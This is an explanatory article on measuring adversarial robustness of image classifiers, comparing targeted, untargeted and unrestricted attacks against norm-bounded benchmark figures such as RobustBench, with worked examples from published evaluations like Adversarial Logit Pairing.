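# Comparing unrestricted adversarial attacks with norm-bounded reference results

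## What a published robustness figure measures

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone alters its input to make it fail. Most research on it deals with image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list ("cat", "ship", "lorry"). A change too small for a person to notice can make an otherwise accurate classifier give a wrong answer. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, provided that its correct answer has stayed the same. They usually measure how well a defence against such pictures works by robust accuracy, the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack.

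RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, lists many of these numbers. The highest robust accuracy it lists for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, is 73.71%. A new paper might attack the model with that score in a different way and print both results together, as in the example below, where the upper figure is real and the lower one is invented.

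| Evaluation | Attacker's goal | Limit on the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard | Any wrong answer (untargeted) | ε = 8/255 per colour value | 73.71% robust accuracy |
| New attack on the same model (invented) | One wrong answer chosen in advance (targeted) | None on pixel changes (unrestricted) | 90% attack success rate |

Subtracting 73.71 from 100 gives about 26 wrong images in every 100, including a few that the model gets wrong with no attack. Comparing that number with 90 doesn't show that the new attack is more than three times as strong, or that the published figure overstated the model's robustness, because the two attacks had different goals and different constraints.

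### The attacker behind the number

A robustness figure is only meaningful alongside a description of the attacker, called a threat model. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

An attack's goal is either untargeted or targeted. Let C(x) be the class that the model gives to image x, and y the correct class. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives the altered image x′ any wrong class, so C(x′) ≠ y. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class y* beforehand and succeeds only if C(x′) = y*. If the model classifies an altered photograph of a cat as "dog", an untargeted attack has succeeded, but a targeted attack with the target "lorry" has failed. With everything else equal, the targeted goal is at least as hard as the untargeted one.

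A permitted set defines the attacker's capabilities. It contains every altered version of an image that the attacker may submit. A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps. A norm measures the overall size of the changes to these numbers. Under the L-infinity norm, the size is the largest change to any one number. Under the L2 norm, it is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). A norm-bounded attack must keep the size at or below a fixed perturbation budget, ε.

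The two norms allow quite different changes to a picture. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 lets the attacker move all 3,072 colour values by up to 8 steps each. An L2 limit of 0.5 lets the attacker move a single value by half the scale, or spread the change evenly and move every value by about 2.3 steps. An unrestricted attack has no norm limit, though its method may constrain the picture in some other way.

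Dong and colleagues describe two ways to search for an adversarial change under a norm. The first is to fix a budget and look for the change within it that hurts the model's performance most. The second is to look for the smallest change that fools the model, and count the attack as a success if that change fits the budget.

The remaining part is what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, and can therefore compute gradients, which give the direction in which a small shift in each colour value increases the model's error. A white-box attacker also knows how the defence works and can design an attack to get around it. In a transfer attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals, so they train a substitute model and make adversarial examples against it, which may also fool the real target. Other attackers can only query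 the model, and see either its output probabilities or only the predicted class.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, assume a full white-box attacker.

### The worst permitted change

Robust accuracy has an exact definition that does not mention any particular attack. Let Δ be the set of permitted changes and let the test set have N images. Then

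Robust accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ min over δ in Δ of 1[C(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

The bracket equals 1 if the model classifies the changed image correctly and 0 otherwise. The minimum is over every permitted change δ, so an image scores 0 if even one δ makes the model misclassify it. The sum counts the images that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change.

This is a much harsher standard than average performance. RobustBench also has leaderboards for common corruptions such as fog or blur, where Croce and colleagues average the accuracy over corruption types and severities because nobody is choosing the corruption to hurt the model. Figures from those tables are not directly comparable with figures from the adversarial tables, although both are percentages.

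Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that count as successes. Papers differ on which images and attempts they include, so the success rate does not necessarily equal one minus the robust accuracy.

Nobody can compute the minimum in the formula for a large network. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard for norm-bounded changes even when the network has a single layer, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Researchers run an attack instead. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a step in the direction given by the gradient and moves the result back inside the budget if it falls outside.

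The accuracy a researcher measures under attack is an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy. If an attack finds a permitted change that fools the model, the model isn't robust on that image, but if it finds nothing, the search may just have been poor. The measured accuracy therefore counts every truly robust image and may also count some fragile ones.

A small demonstration in the software package that Croce and colleagues distribute makes the point with 50 CIFAR-10 images. The model, from 2019, gets 46 of them right before any attack. A simple PGD attack leaves 29 correct, or 58%. A better version of PGD leaves 27, and a further run with a different loss function breaks one more, leaving 26, or 52%. The model did not change between runs. Only the search improved, and whoever had stopped after the simple attack would have published the higher number. (The same model's figure in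 the full CIFAR-10 table is 59.53%; fifty images make a small sample.)

The error can be far larger than six points. One defence from 2020, which replaces a network's usual activation functions with a rule that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. Croce and colleagues measured 18.50% with their standard evaluation, and 7.40% when they ran one of its component attacks from 30 random starts instead of one. On the current RobustBench table, three published defences have a robust accuracy below 0.3%, and one of them has 0.00%, the same as a model with no defence.

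Certified methods instead give a lower limit on robust accuracy, by proving that no permitted change can fool the model on a given image. One RobustBench entry has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured one of 32.64%, so the true value lies within that 0.4-point range. This certainty comes at the expense of accuracy on unaltered images, which is only 44.73%. Most of the leaderboard has no such proof. Croce and colleagues chose to report only upper limits because lower limits tend to underestimate robustness badly, especially for models not trained for certification.

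### How RobustBench produces its figures

The benchmark fixes the datasets and budgets in advance. For CIFAR-10 and the hundred-class CIFAR-100, the L-infinity budget is 8/255 and the L2 budget is 0.5. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes, the L-infinity budget is 4/255. Croce and colleagues took these values from earlier researchers, who chose them so that the true label should stay the same for any picture within the budget.

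*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 defended models across four of the benchmark's tracks. The table gives its counts and means, along with the highest robust accuracy from the lists in Croce and colleagues' software package.

| Track | Budget | Models | Mean robust accuracy | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 8/255 | 98 | 53.44% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.5 | 20 | 76.36% | 84.97% |
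| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 8/255 | 38 | 32.12% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 4/255 | 30 | 46.69% | 59.68% |

A robust accuracy of 60% would be unremarkable in the second row but a record in the third. One 2023 training method, applied to the same network design each time, reached robust accuracies of 70.69%, 84.97% and 42.66% in the three CIFAR tracks.

The figures come from AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that run one after another, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The first is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and tries to raise the cross-entropy loss, the ordinary measure of how little probability the model gives to the correct class. The second uses the same method with a different loss, which depends on the margin between class scores and does not change if all the scores are multiplied by a constant. The third, FAB, searches for the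 smallest change that moves an image into a particular wrong class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image and keeps those that move the model's output closer to an error. A large part of AutoAttack's appeal is that none of the four attacks needs tuning by hand, since a badly chosen step size can make a model look stronger than it is.

The leaderboard reports untargeted robustness, even though the FAB component is a targeted attack. FAB uses target classes only to search for a misclassification. If it tries for "dog" and misses, then tries for "ship" and hits, the image counts as broken, and the same is true the other way round. An early version of the RobustBench home page correctly put "Untargeted" in the heading of its CIFAR-10 tables. For a targeted success rate, like the one in the invented row, the attacker names "ship" beforehand, and "dog"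 counts as a failure.

Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of classifier from RobustBench. The first kind has gradients that are generally zero, for instance because it rounds the input to a few coarse levels, so a tiny shift changes nothing and gives the attacker no direction to follow. The second has randomness in the computation from image to answer. Its gradient, and possibly its answer, varies from run to run, so even the definition of robust accuracy has to change. The third runs an optimisation loop on each image before answering, and computing a gradient through the loop is very difficult or takes an enormous amount of computation. In their experience, such defences mostly obstruct gradient-based attacks without making the model much more robust. They accept that the rule may bias the leaderboard but think inflated numbers would be worse. Because of these exclusions, a defence's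 absence from RobustBench is not evidence that it is weak.

AutoAttack can still fail on a model that meets the rules. Croce and colleagues found a warning sign in the 2020 defence whose accuracy fell from 52.4% to 7.40%. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, had lowered that model's accuracy by more than 10 points after the white-box attacks had run. Because Square Attack has less access to the model, it should not succeed where the white-box attacks fail. When it does, they are probably following misleading gradients. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2%, and the entry gets a flag.

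### The column for stronger attacks

For the same reason the leaderboard has two columns of robust accuracy. One contains the AutoAttack result. The other has the best known figure, meaning the lowest that any accepted evaluation has reached, including adaptive attacks that somebody built for that one defence. For most entries the two agree or differ by a few hundredths of a point, which is some reassurance about AutoAttack. The exceptions are instructive. In three RobustBench entries, researchers took a model already on the leaderboard and added a component to it:

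| Original model | Original, best known | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (2021) | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each addition appears to improve robustness under AutoAttack, by almost five points in the last row, but under a stronger attack each modified model scores slightly below the original. The addition in the upper two rows is MeanSparse, an operator that suppresses small variations inside the network. The stronger attack on it uses an approximate gradient where the true one is of little use. In the last row, adversarial examples transferred from the original model were enough to remove the apparent gain. The original models' figures are also upper limits, so the table does not prove that the additions reduced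 robustness, but it does show that the apparent gains came from AutoAttack's failure to find adversarial examples.

Which model ranks first on RobustBench depends on the column. Bunzel names the MeanSparse model as the most robust on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%, which is the AutoAttack figure, but the model ranks second by the best known figure. A paper that quotes "the RobustBench number" should therefore give the column as well as the model.

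RobustBench's leaderboard is undated, but its CIFAR-10 leader, the WideResNet-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues, is also listed first in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). The model dates from 2024 and was trained with 300 million synthetic images. It classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, and the attack lowers its accuracy by about 20 points. RobustBench's top ImageNet entry is a Swin-L network trained with a method named MIMIR, with a robust accuracy of 59.68%. Outside the leaderboard, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% under AutoAttack on ImageNet for a model with a billion parameters, trained on a billion images. The two ImageNet figures are comparable only if both use a perturbation budget of 4/255.

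People who rank defences routinely make that kind of check. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares models only when the task, norm, budget, attack settings, test images and scoring rule are the same. It makes no claims across L2 and L-infinity tables, and even within one table it doesn't treat AutoAttack's ranking as ground truth. Small changes to the evaluation can affect the results. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a quarter of the test images and a reduced set of attacks to save computing time, and its accuracies were about 0.5% above the leaderboard's. RobustBench even footnotes entries that use a budget of 0.031 (about 7.9/255) instead of the required 8/255. It couldn't add such a footnote to the invented row in the opening table, because that row has no budget.

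## Any wrong answer or one chosen answer

For the same model, image and permitted set, the targeted goal is at least as hard as the untargeted one, because any altered image that produces the chosen wrong answer also meets the untargeted goal. But an untargeted success may produce a different wrong answer from the chosen one.

Distances follow the same order. Let d_t(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes the model give image x the wrong class t, and let d(x) be the size of the smallest change that produces any wrong class at all. Then

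d(x) = min over t ≠ y of d_t(x)

where y is the correct class. The nearest wrong class sets the untargeted distance, and all the others are at least as far away. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe an untargeted attack in these terms, as a quicker and often less accurate way of attacking every wrong class in turn and keeping the closest result.

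The example below uses ten invented images to show the effect on success rates. Distances are L-infinity, in steps of 1/255, and the attacker picked one target class for all ten images in advance.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest wrong class | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 14 | 18 | 22 | 30 |
| Distance to the target class | 6 | 11 | 9 | 20 | 25 | 16 | 40 | 35 | 28 | 50 |

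An ideal attacker succeeds on an image whenever the distance is within the budget. At 8/255, the untargeted attacker succeeds on images 1 to 4 and the targeted attacker only on image 1.

| Budget | Untargeted success rate | Targeted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 40% | 10% |
| 16/255 | 70% | 40% |
| 30/255 | 100% | 70% |
| 64/255 | 100% | 100% |

The targeted rate is never above the untargeted rate in the same row, but it can match or exceed an untargeted rate from a row with a smaller budget. An untargeted attack at 8/255 and a targeted attack at 16/255 both score 40%, which would look like a tie in a table that left out the budgets. If a paper compared the targeted 100% at 64/255 with the untargeted 40% at 8/255, the harder goal would seem easier, purely because of the larger budget. Removing the limit altogether has the same effect.

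### Real attacks can break the order

An ideal attacker always finds a successful change if the permitted set contains one, but real untargeted attacks sometimes miss an error that a targeted attack would have found.

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, give a small example with three classes and a single number as input, which the attacker may move left or right by up to ε. Near the left edge of this range, one wrong class scores higher than the correct class. Towards the right edge, the other wrong class's score gets closer to the correct class's score but never exceeds it. An ordinary untargeted PGD attack starts at a random point and tries to increase the highest wrong score minus the correct score. If it starts in the right half, it moves to the right edge and stops there with the answer still correct. Each start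 has a 50% chance of failing this way, so an attack with two random starts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%. An attack that uses one start to target each wrong class succeeds every time.

Gowal and colleagues named this method MultiTargeted. Like the FAB component of AutoAttack, it is an untargeted attack that searches for the wrong classes one at a time. They prove that it always finds the best permitted change if the model is linear, the permitted set is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points) and there is at least one start for each wrong class. In a million trials on random linear classifiers with three classes, ordinary PGD with two starts found an error in 96.16% of the cases where one existed, and in 92.39% of the cases where only one of the two wrong classes was within reach. They point out that good classifiers tend to have few reachable wrong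 classes, so ordinary PGD tends to be more likely to miss an error when the model is better.

The proof doesn't extend to deep networks in general, and Gowal and colleagues can construct cases where ordinary PGD does better. Their measurements are also mixed. MultiTargeted lowered the accuracy of a well-known adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model to 44.03% at 8/255, then the lowest on that model's public leaderboard. On the corresponding model for the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST, carefully tuned ordinary PGD was slightly stronger, lowering accuracy to 88.21% compared with 88.36% for MultiTargeted. No single loss function is always best either. In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022), a margin loss worked best on average but was weaker than cross-entropy on some models, and switching between cross-entropy and a margin-type loss within one run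 was stronger than using either alone.

If a targeted attack has a higher success rate than an untargeted one on the same model, images and permitted set, the untargeted attack was too weak. An easy fix is to count every targeted success as an untargeted success too.

Accuracies under untargeted and targeted attacks are comparable only if the attacks have the same budget. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) attacked six models under both goals. For the L-infinity attacks, they chose a separate budget for each model and goal so that the best attack would leave about 50% accuracy. This helps in ranking attacks against each other but makes the two goals incomparable. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, their attack left 57.0% accuracy in the untargeted test, with a budget of 0.03, and 37.6% in the targeted test, with a budget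 of 0.06, so the lower targeted accuracy doesn't show that the targeted attack was stronger. Their L2 results can be compared because they measured the smallest successful change instead of fixing a budget. The median change for the same CIFAR-10 model was 0.72 untargeted and 1.16 targeted. For an undefended ImageNet network, it was 0.13 untargeted and 0.40 targeted.

### The choice of target

A targeted success rate also depends on how the target is chosen. An attacker can draw a wrong class at random, take the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability, or try many classes and report the easiest or the hardest. Carlini and Wagner tested their L2 attack on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images. It needed an average change of 0.32 for the easiest target, 0.96 for a random one and 2.22 for the hardest. To save time, they tried only 100 of the possible targets for each image,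 so the true extremes are probably further apart.

Reporting the easiest target is an untargeted evaluation under another name. Carlini and Wagner's own table heads that column "untargeted".

Their attack reached every target on every image because they recorded the size of the change without limiting it. With a fixed budget, the choice of target affects the success rate instead. In *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes*, Addepalli, B.S. and colleagues (2020) ran PGD for 1,000 steps against one CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 and varied only the attack's goal. The model classifies 82.4% of unaltered images correctly.

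| Attacker's goal | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Any wrong answer | 34.4% |
| Random target | 63.1% |
| Least likely target | 65.2% |

The untargeted and random-target results differ by nearly 29 points, more than the gap between the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench and many mediocre ones. The difference comes entirely from whether the attack could cause any wrong answer or had to cause a randomly chosen one.

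Weak attacks exaggerate the difference between causing any wrong answer and causing a chosen one. The fast gradient sign method, a forerunner of PGD, takes a single step in the direction given by the gradient. When Carlini and Wagner let it use whatever step size worked, it caused some wrong answer on every ImageNet image but reached a random target on only 2% and the hardest target on none. A version with many small steps succeeded on 100% of images untargeted, 99% with random targets and 98% with the hardest. Someone who tested only the single-step method might have concluded that the model was nearly immune to targeted attacks.

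### Dog breeds

Untargeted attacks are the stricter test of a model, but some researchers prefer targeted attacks on ImageNet because many of its classes are similar. About 130 of the thousand classes are kinds of dog, and an untargeted attack succeeds if it makes the model mistake one breed for another. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, give the example of a German shepherd classified as a Doberman, and doubt that such an error means much. They ran untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet they drew a random target for each image.

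Later measurements support the worry. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) took 19,025 images that seven networks all classified correctly, made adversarial examples against one network, and recorded which wrong class the other networks gave them. Of the successful examples made from pictures of dogs or their close relatives, 84.6% were assigned to another class in the same group. An even spread of errors over the 999 wrong classes would have put about 13% there. Of the successful bird examples, 71.4% were classified as another bird, although birds have only 59 classes. Across all the images, 71% of the successes landed in one of the five classes that the network had ranked highest for the unaltered picture.

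These are transfer attacks with a budget of 38/255, more than nine times the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet. A white-box attack at 4/255 may spread its errors differently. I expect the smaller budget to favour neighbouring classes even more, but this experiment can't show whether it does.

Redefining a wrong answer can exclude breed swaps while keeping the attack untargeted. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) sorts the thousand ImageNet labels into 11 broad groups and doesn't allow its attack to pick a label from the image's own group. The distance to the nearest class outside that group is at least the ordinary untargeted distance and at most the distance to any particular target outside the group. The success rate under this rule therefore lies between the untargeted and targeted rates, at least for ideal attackers. Choosing targets at random also avoids most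 breed swaps, but a picture of a dog still has about a 13% chance of being assigned another dog as its target.

You can't tell from the dataset alone whether an attack was targeted. *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (2023) uses targeted attacks on MNIST and untargeted ones on ImageNet, on the grounds that targeting each of a thousand classes is impractical. Athalye and colleagues follow the opposite convention. RobustBench's ImageNet figures also come from untargeted attacks, so an attack that only changes an animal's predicted breed still counts as a success.

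### A strong attack and a weak defence

Athalye and colleagues recommend targeted attacks for evaluating attacks, and add that robustness to untargeted attacks is harder for a defender to show. An attacker can prove that a model fails by causing any wrong answer, so reaching a chosen class is more than the proof requires. A defender who shows only that attackers miss a chosen class has not shown that they would miss the other wrong classes. On ImageNet, testing a model against one random target per image covers only one of the 999 wrong classes for that image.

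In the ten-image example at 8/255, the model withstands attacks toward the chosen target on 90% of the images but untargeted attacks on only 60%. Both numbers are correct, but the first makes the model look much more robust.

For the same reason, a targeted result gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. If an attacker stays within the reference result's permitted set and reaches the target on 90% of all test images, the model's robust accuracy is at most 10%. If the attacker reaches it on only 10%, the robust accuracy could be anything from zero to 90%.

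### Adversarial Logit Pairing

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed a defence that shows how these distinctions work in practice. Logits are the raw class scores that a network computes before it turns them into probabilities. Adversarial Logit Pairing (ALP) adds a penalty to the training loss when the logits for a clean image differ from those for an adversarial version of it. The penalty is meant to make the network treat the two as the same picture.

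Kannan and colleagues reported that an ImageNet model trained this way kept 27.9% accuracy under white-box attack at ε = 16/255. Ordinary adversarial training gave 3.9%, and the best earlier defence in their comparison had 1.5%. They cited the dog-breed argument and used only targeted attacks, with random or least likely targets and at most 10 steps. The 27.9% is the model's lowest accuracy under any attack in their suite.

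In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked an ALP model that Kannan and colleagues had released, using the same budget and up to 1,000 steps.

| Evaluation | Attacker's goal | Most steps | Correct answers | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kannan and colleagues | Random or least likely target | 10 | 27.9% | – |
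| Engstrom and colleagues | Random target | 1,000 | 0.6% | 98.6% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | Any wrong answer | 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The 0.6% and 98.6% in the middle row add up to only 99.2% because the model can respond to a targeted attack with the correct class, the target class or another wrong class. The remaining 0.8% of images fell into the last category. In an untargeted attack, every wrong answer is a success, so the bottom row adds up to 100%. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine the targeted success rate. Kannan and colleagues' 27.9% accuracy is compatible with a targeted success rate of 72.1% or one far lower.

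Accuracy in the table fell by 27.3 points between two targeted evaluations with the same budget and by only another half point when the goal became untargeted, so that change explains little of the drop. Engstrom and colleagues first ran the evaluation code that came with the defence and found that raising the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100 lowered the accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own attack and ran it until it converged. Their plots of the loss around test images suggest that the extra steps mattered because ALP sometimes makes the loss surface bumpier, so gradient steps take longer to reach an error that already exists.

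Engstrom and colleagues wrote to the creators of ALP, who acknowledged the result but replied that the figures in their paper came from different models, which they had not released. Some of the gap between the 27.9% and the 0.6% could therefore be due to differences between the models.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) ran the missing control in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They took another released ALP model, which Kannan and colleagues had fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet (a smaller version of ImageNet), and varied only the effort of the PGD attack, keeping the budget of 16/255 and the random-target goal fixed. The right-hand column gives their results for a model they trained only on targeted adversarial examples, without ALP.

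| PGD attack | Released ALP model | Adversarial training alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, one start | 31.8% | 25.5% |
| 400 steps of twice the size, one start | 10.0% | 19.5% |
| The same with 100 starts | 3.6% | 16.3% |

With the attacker's goal unchanged, increasing the attack effort lowered the ALP model's apparent robustness by 28 points. The ALP model leads by six points under the weak attack but trails by almost 13 under the strongest. This is good evidence that attack effort, rather than the attacker's goal, also caused most of the original fall, though only a test of the unreleased models could prove it.

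Mosbach and colleagues judge the method more favourably than the released model. They point out that Engstrom and colleagues tested a model trained only on clean examples, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommend combining ALP with adversarial training. Under the strongest attack on Tiny ImageNet, that combination kept an accuracy of 16.5%, against 16.3% for adversarial training alone, but it lost 4.2 points on unaltered images. The attack's goal also mattered during training. Kannan and colleagues had trained their ImageNet models against targeted attacks, which Engstrom and colleagues criticised because such attacks push an image towards one chosen class instead of finding the change that hurts the model most. When Mosbach and colleagues trained models against untargeted attacks instead, the models became more robust.

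## How the size limit sets the success rate

All the tests of Adversarial Logit Pairing used a budget of ε = 16/255. The same model could have had a different accuracy at another budget, because an attack's success rate depends on ε and a published figure gives the rate at only one value.

The curve follows from the untargeted distance d(x) in the previous section, which is 0 if the model already gets the image wrong. The success rate of an ideal untargeted attacker over all N test images is then

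S(ε) = (1/N) · (number of images with d(xᵢ) ≤ ε)

and the robust accuracy at the same budget is 1 − S(ε). The curve never falls as ε grows, because every change that fits a small budget also fits a larger one.

For some defended models, a small increase in the size limit sharply raises the attack success rate. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, measured the smallest successful changes for several defended models. One adversarially trained MNIST model keeps 88.0% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.3, according to the strongest evaluation they cite, so attacks succeed on 12% of the images. The best attack in their own comparison broke half of the images with changes of 0.330 or less, so a budget a tenth larger raises the success rate from 12% to about 50%. On a defended CIFAR-10 model, the success rate rises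 more gradually, from 40.5% at 8/255 (0.031) to 50% at 0.040. These comparisons are slightly rough because the 50% figures come from 1,000 test images.

Two models' curves can also cross. In the table below, model A is the ten-image example from the previous section, whose untargeted distances range from 2 to 30 steps of 1/255. Model B is also invented, with distances of 1, 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 20, 26, 33 and 40 steps.

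| Budget | Success rate on model A | Success rate on model B |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 40% | 60% |
| 16/255 | 70% | 60% |
| 24/255 | 90% | 70% |
| 40/255 | 100% | 100% |

Model A is more robust at 8/255 and model B is more robust at 16/255. Summarizing each curve by an average distance doesn't give a single ranking either, because model A has the larger median (10.5 steps against 6) but model B has the larger mean (13.9 against 12.1).

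### Why the curve must reach 100%

When colour values run from 0 to 1, no two images can differ by more than 1 under the L-infinity norm, so at ε = 1 the permitted set contains every possible image, whatever the starting image. An untargeted attacker needs just one image that the model puts in a different class, and such an image exists unless the model assigns every image to the same class. A targeted attacker who has to turn a cat into a "lorry" can submit a real photograph of a lorry. The model correctly classifies it as "lorry", so C(x′) = y* and the attempt counts as a success. Under the L2 norm, the permitted set on CIFAR-10 contains every possible image at a budget of 55.4, the square root of 3,072.

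The lorry photograph is not an adversarial example, because its correct answer is no longer "cat". But it still counts towards the success rate unless the evaluator limits the size of the change or checks the image in some other way.

The attack success rate gets close to 100% well before the budget is large enough to allow every possible image. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that an L-infinity budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image into the same solid grey. The model assigns that grey image a single label, which is correct for at most one class. CIFAR-10 has the same number of test images in each of its ten classes, so no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 10% at this budget, and the same reasoning gives a limit of 1% on CIFAR-100.

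Real images of other classes set a similar upper limit on distances. For MNIST, Carlini and colleagues report the L2 distance from each digit to the most similar image with a different label, and the median is below 9. Any claim that a model's median distance is larger must be wrong.

Evaluators test their attacks by raising the size limit. If an attacker may submit any image, a successful one exists, so an attack that still fails has a fault in its search or its code. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise extending the curve of success rate against size limit until it reaches 100%, and they treat any fall in the curve as a sign of a flawed attack. The size limit needed for this test depends on the dataset. People can often still read an MNIST digit after noise of 0.3, whereas noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 pictures unrecognisable.

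Reaching 100% in this test is evidence that the attack works, at least for large changes, but not that the model is weak, because any model that can give more than one answer would produce the same result. For attacks without a size limit, Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to report how large the changes were instead of how often the attack succeeded. They recommend a plot of success against size or, if there is room for only one number, the mean or median size. Researchers can still report a success rate by choosing a size threshold, stating it, and counting every larger change as a failure.

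The invented row in the report's opening table has a 90% success rate with no limit on pixel changes. This is 10 points below what an attacker could get by submitting photographs of the target class, though it looks high next to a reference result. Either the search failed on the remaining images, or the attack's method restricted the pictures in a way not shown in the table.

### Attacks that look for the smallest change

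Many attacks without a size limit still search for the smallest change that fools the model. They are unrestricted in the sense that a change of any size counts as a success. The Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool are two well-known examples.

Carlini and Wagner search for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

where ‖δ‖ is the L2 size. The function f measures how far the target class's score is behind the highest other score, and equals zero once the target has caught up. The weight c sets the balance between the two terms. If c is too small, the attack keeps the change tiny and never reaches the target. If c is too large, it reaches the target with a bigger change than necessary. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works, using 20 rounds of a binary search for each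 image.

The formula does not limit the size of δ. An image that is hard to attack needs a larger change, but the attack still counts as a success, so the success rate is normally about 100%. On an undefended MNIST model, the attack succeeded every time, although the average L2 change was 1.94 for the easiest target, 3.47 for a random one and 6.03 for the hardest.

DeepFool treats the network as if it were linear, with a flat boundary between each pair of classes. Under that assumption, the L2 distance from an image to the boundary between the correct class y and another class l is

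|f_l(x) − f_y(x)| / ‖∇f_l(x) − ∇f_y(x)‖

where f_l and f_y are the two class scores and ∇ denotes the gradient. DeepFool moves the image to the nearest boundary according to this formula. Since the real network isn't linear, the answer may not have changed, so DeepFool recalculates the boundaries from the new position and moves again. It stops at the first wrong answer.

Stopping at the first misclassification makes DeepFool fast but inaccurate. Croce and Hein (2020) explain in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that its steps ignore the original image's position, so it typically goes further than it needs to. Their own attack, FAB, now part of AutoAttack, draws each step towards the original image. After finding a misclassified image, it moves a tenth of the way back and keeps searching for a closer one. Pintor and colleagues' attack gets a similar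 effect by enlarging the budget while the model classifies the image correctly and shrinking it when the classification is wrong.

Addepalli and colleagues ran both older attacks on six CIFAR-10 models that differ only in how they were trained. Mixup trains on blends of two images. Bit-plane consistency, their own method, trains the network to give similar scores to an image and a coarsely rounded copy of it. The right-hand column shows each model's accuracy under an untargeted PGD attack with 1,000 steps and an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

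| Training method | Carlini-Wagner success | Carlini-Wagner mean L2 | DeepFool success | DeepFool mean L2 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | 0.108 | 94.66% | 0.176 | 0.0% |
| Mixup | 100% | 0.104 | 93.37% | 0.168 | 0.0% |
| Single-step adversarial | 100% | 0.078 | 95.12% | 0.306 | 0.0% |
| Regularised single-step adversarial | 100% | 0.745 | 89.75% | 1.362 | 45.8% |
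| PGD adversarial | 100% | 0.697 | 90.78% | 1.098 | 47.0% |
| Bit-plane consistency | 100% | 0.804 | 89.51% | 2.755 | 34.4% |

The Carlini-Wagner attack has no size limit, and its success rate is 100% both on a model that keeps 47.0% accuracy at 8/255 and on one that keeps none. If a paper printed that 100% beside the 47.0%, the defence would seem to have failed, when the attack had only made larger changes. DeepFool has no size limit either, so when it missed 5 to 10% of images, it was because its search failed.

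The mean distances from the Carlini-Wagner attack are more informative. They are about 0.1 or less for the three models with zero accuracy at 8/255 and about 0.7 or more for the others. But they don't reproduce the ranking in the right-hand column. The bit-plane model has the largest mean distance but only the third-highest accuracy, possibly because the distances are in L2 and the accuracies use an L-infinity budget. Another possible reason is that a few very robust images can raise the mean without much affecting the accuracy at a particular budget.

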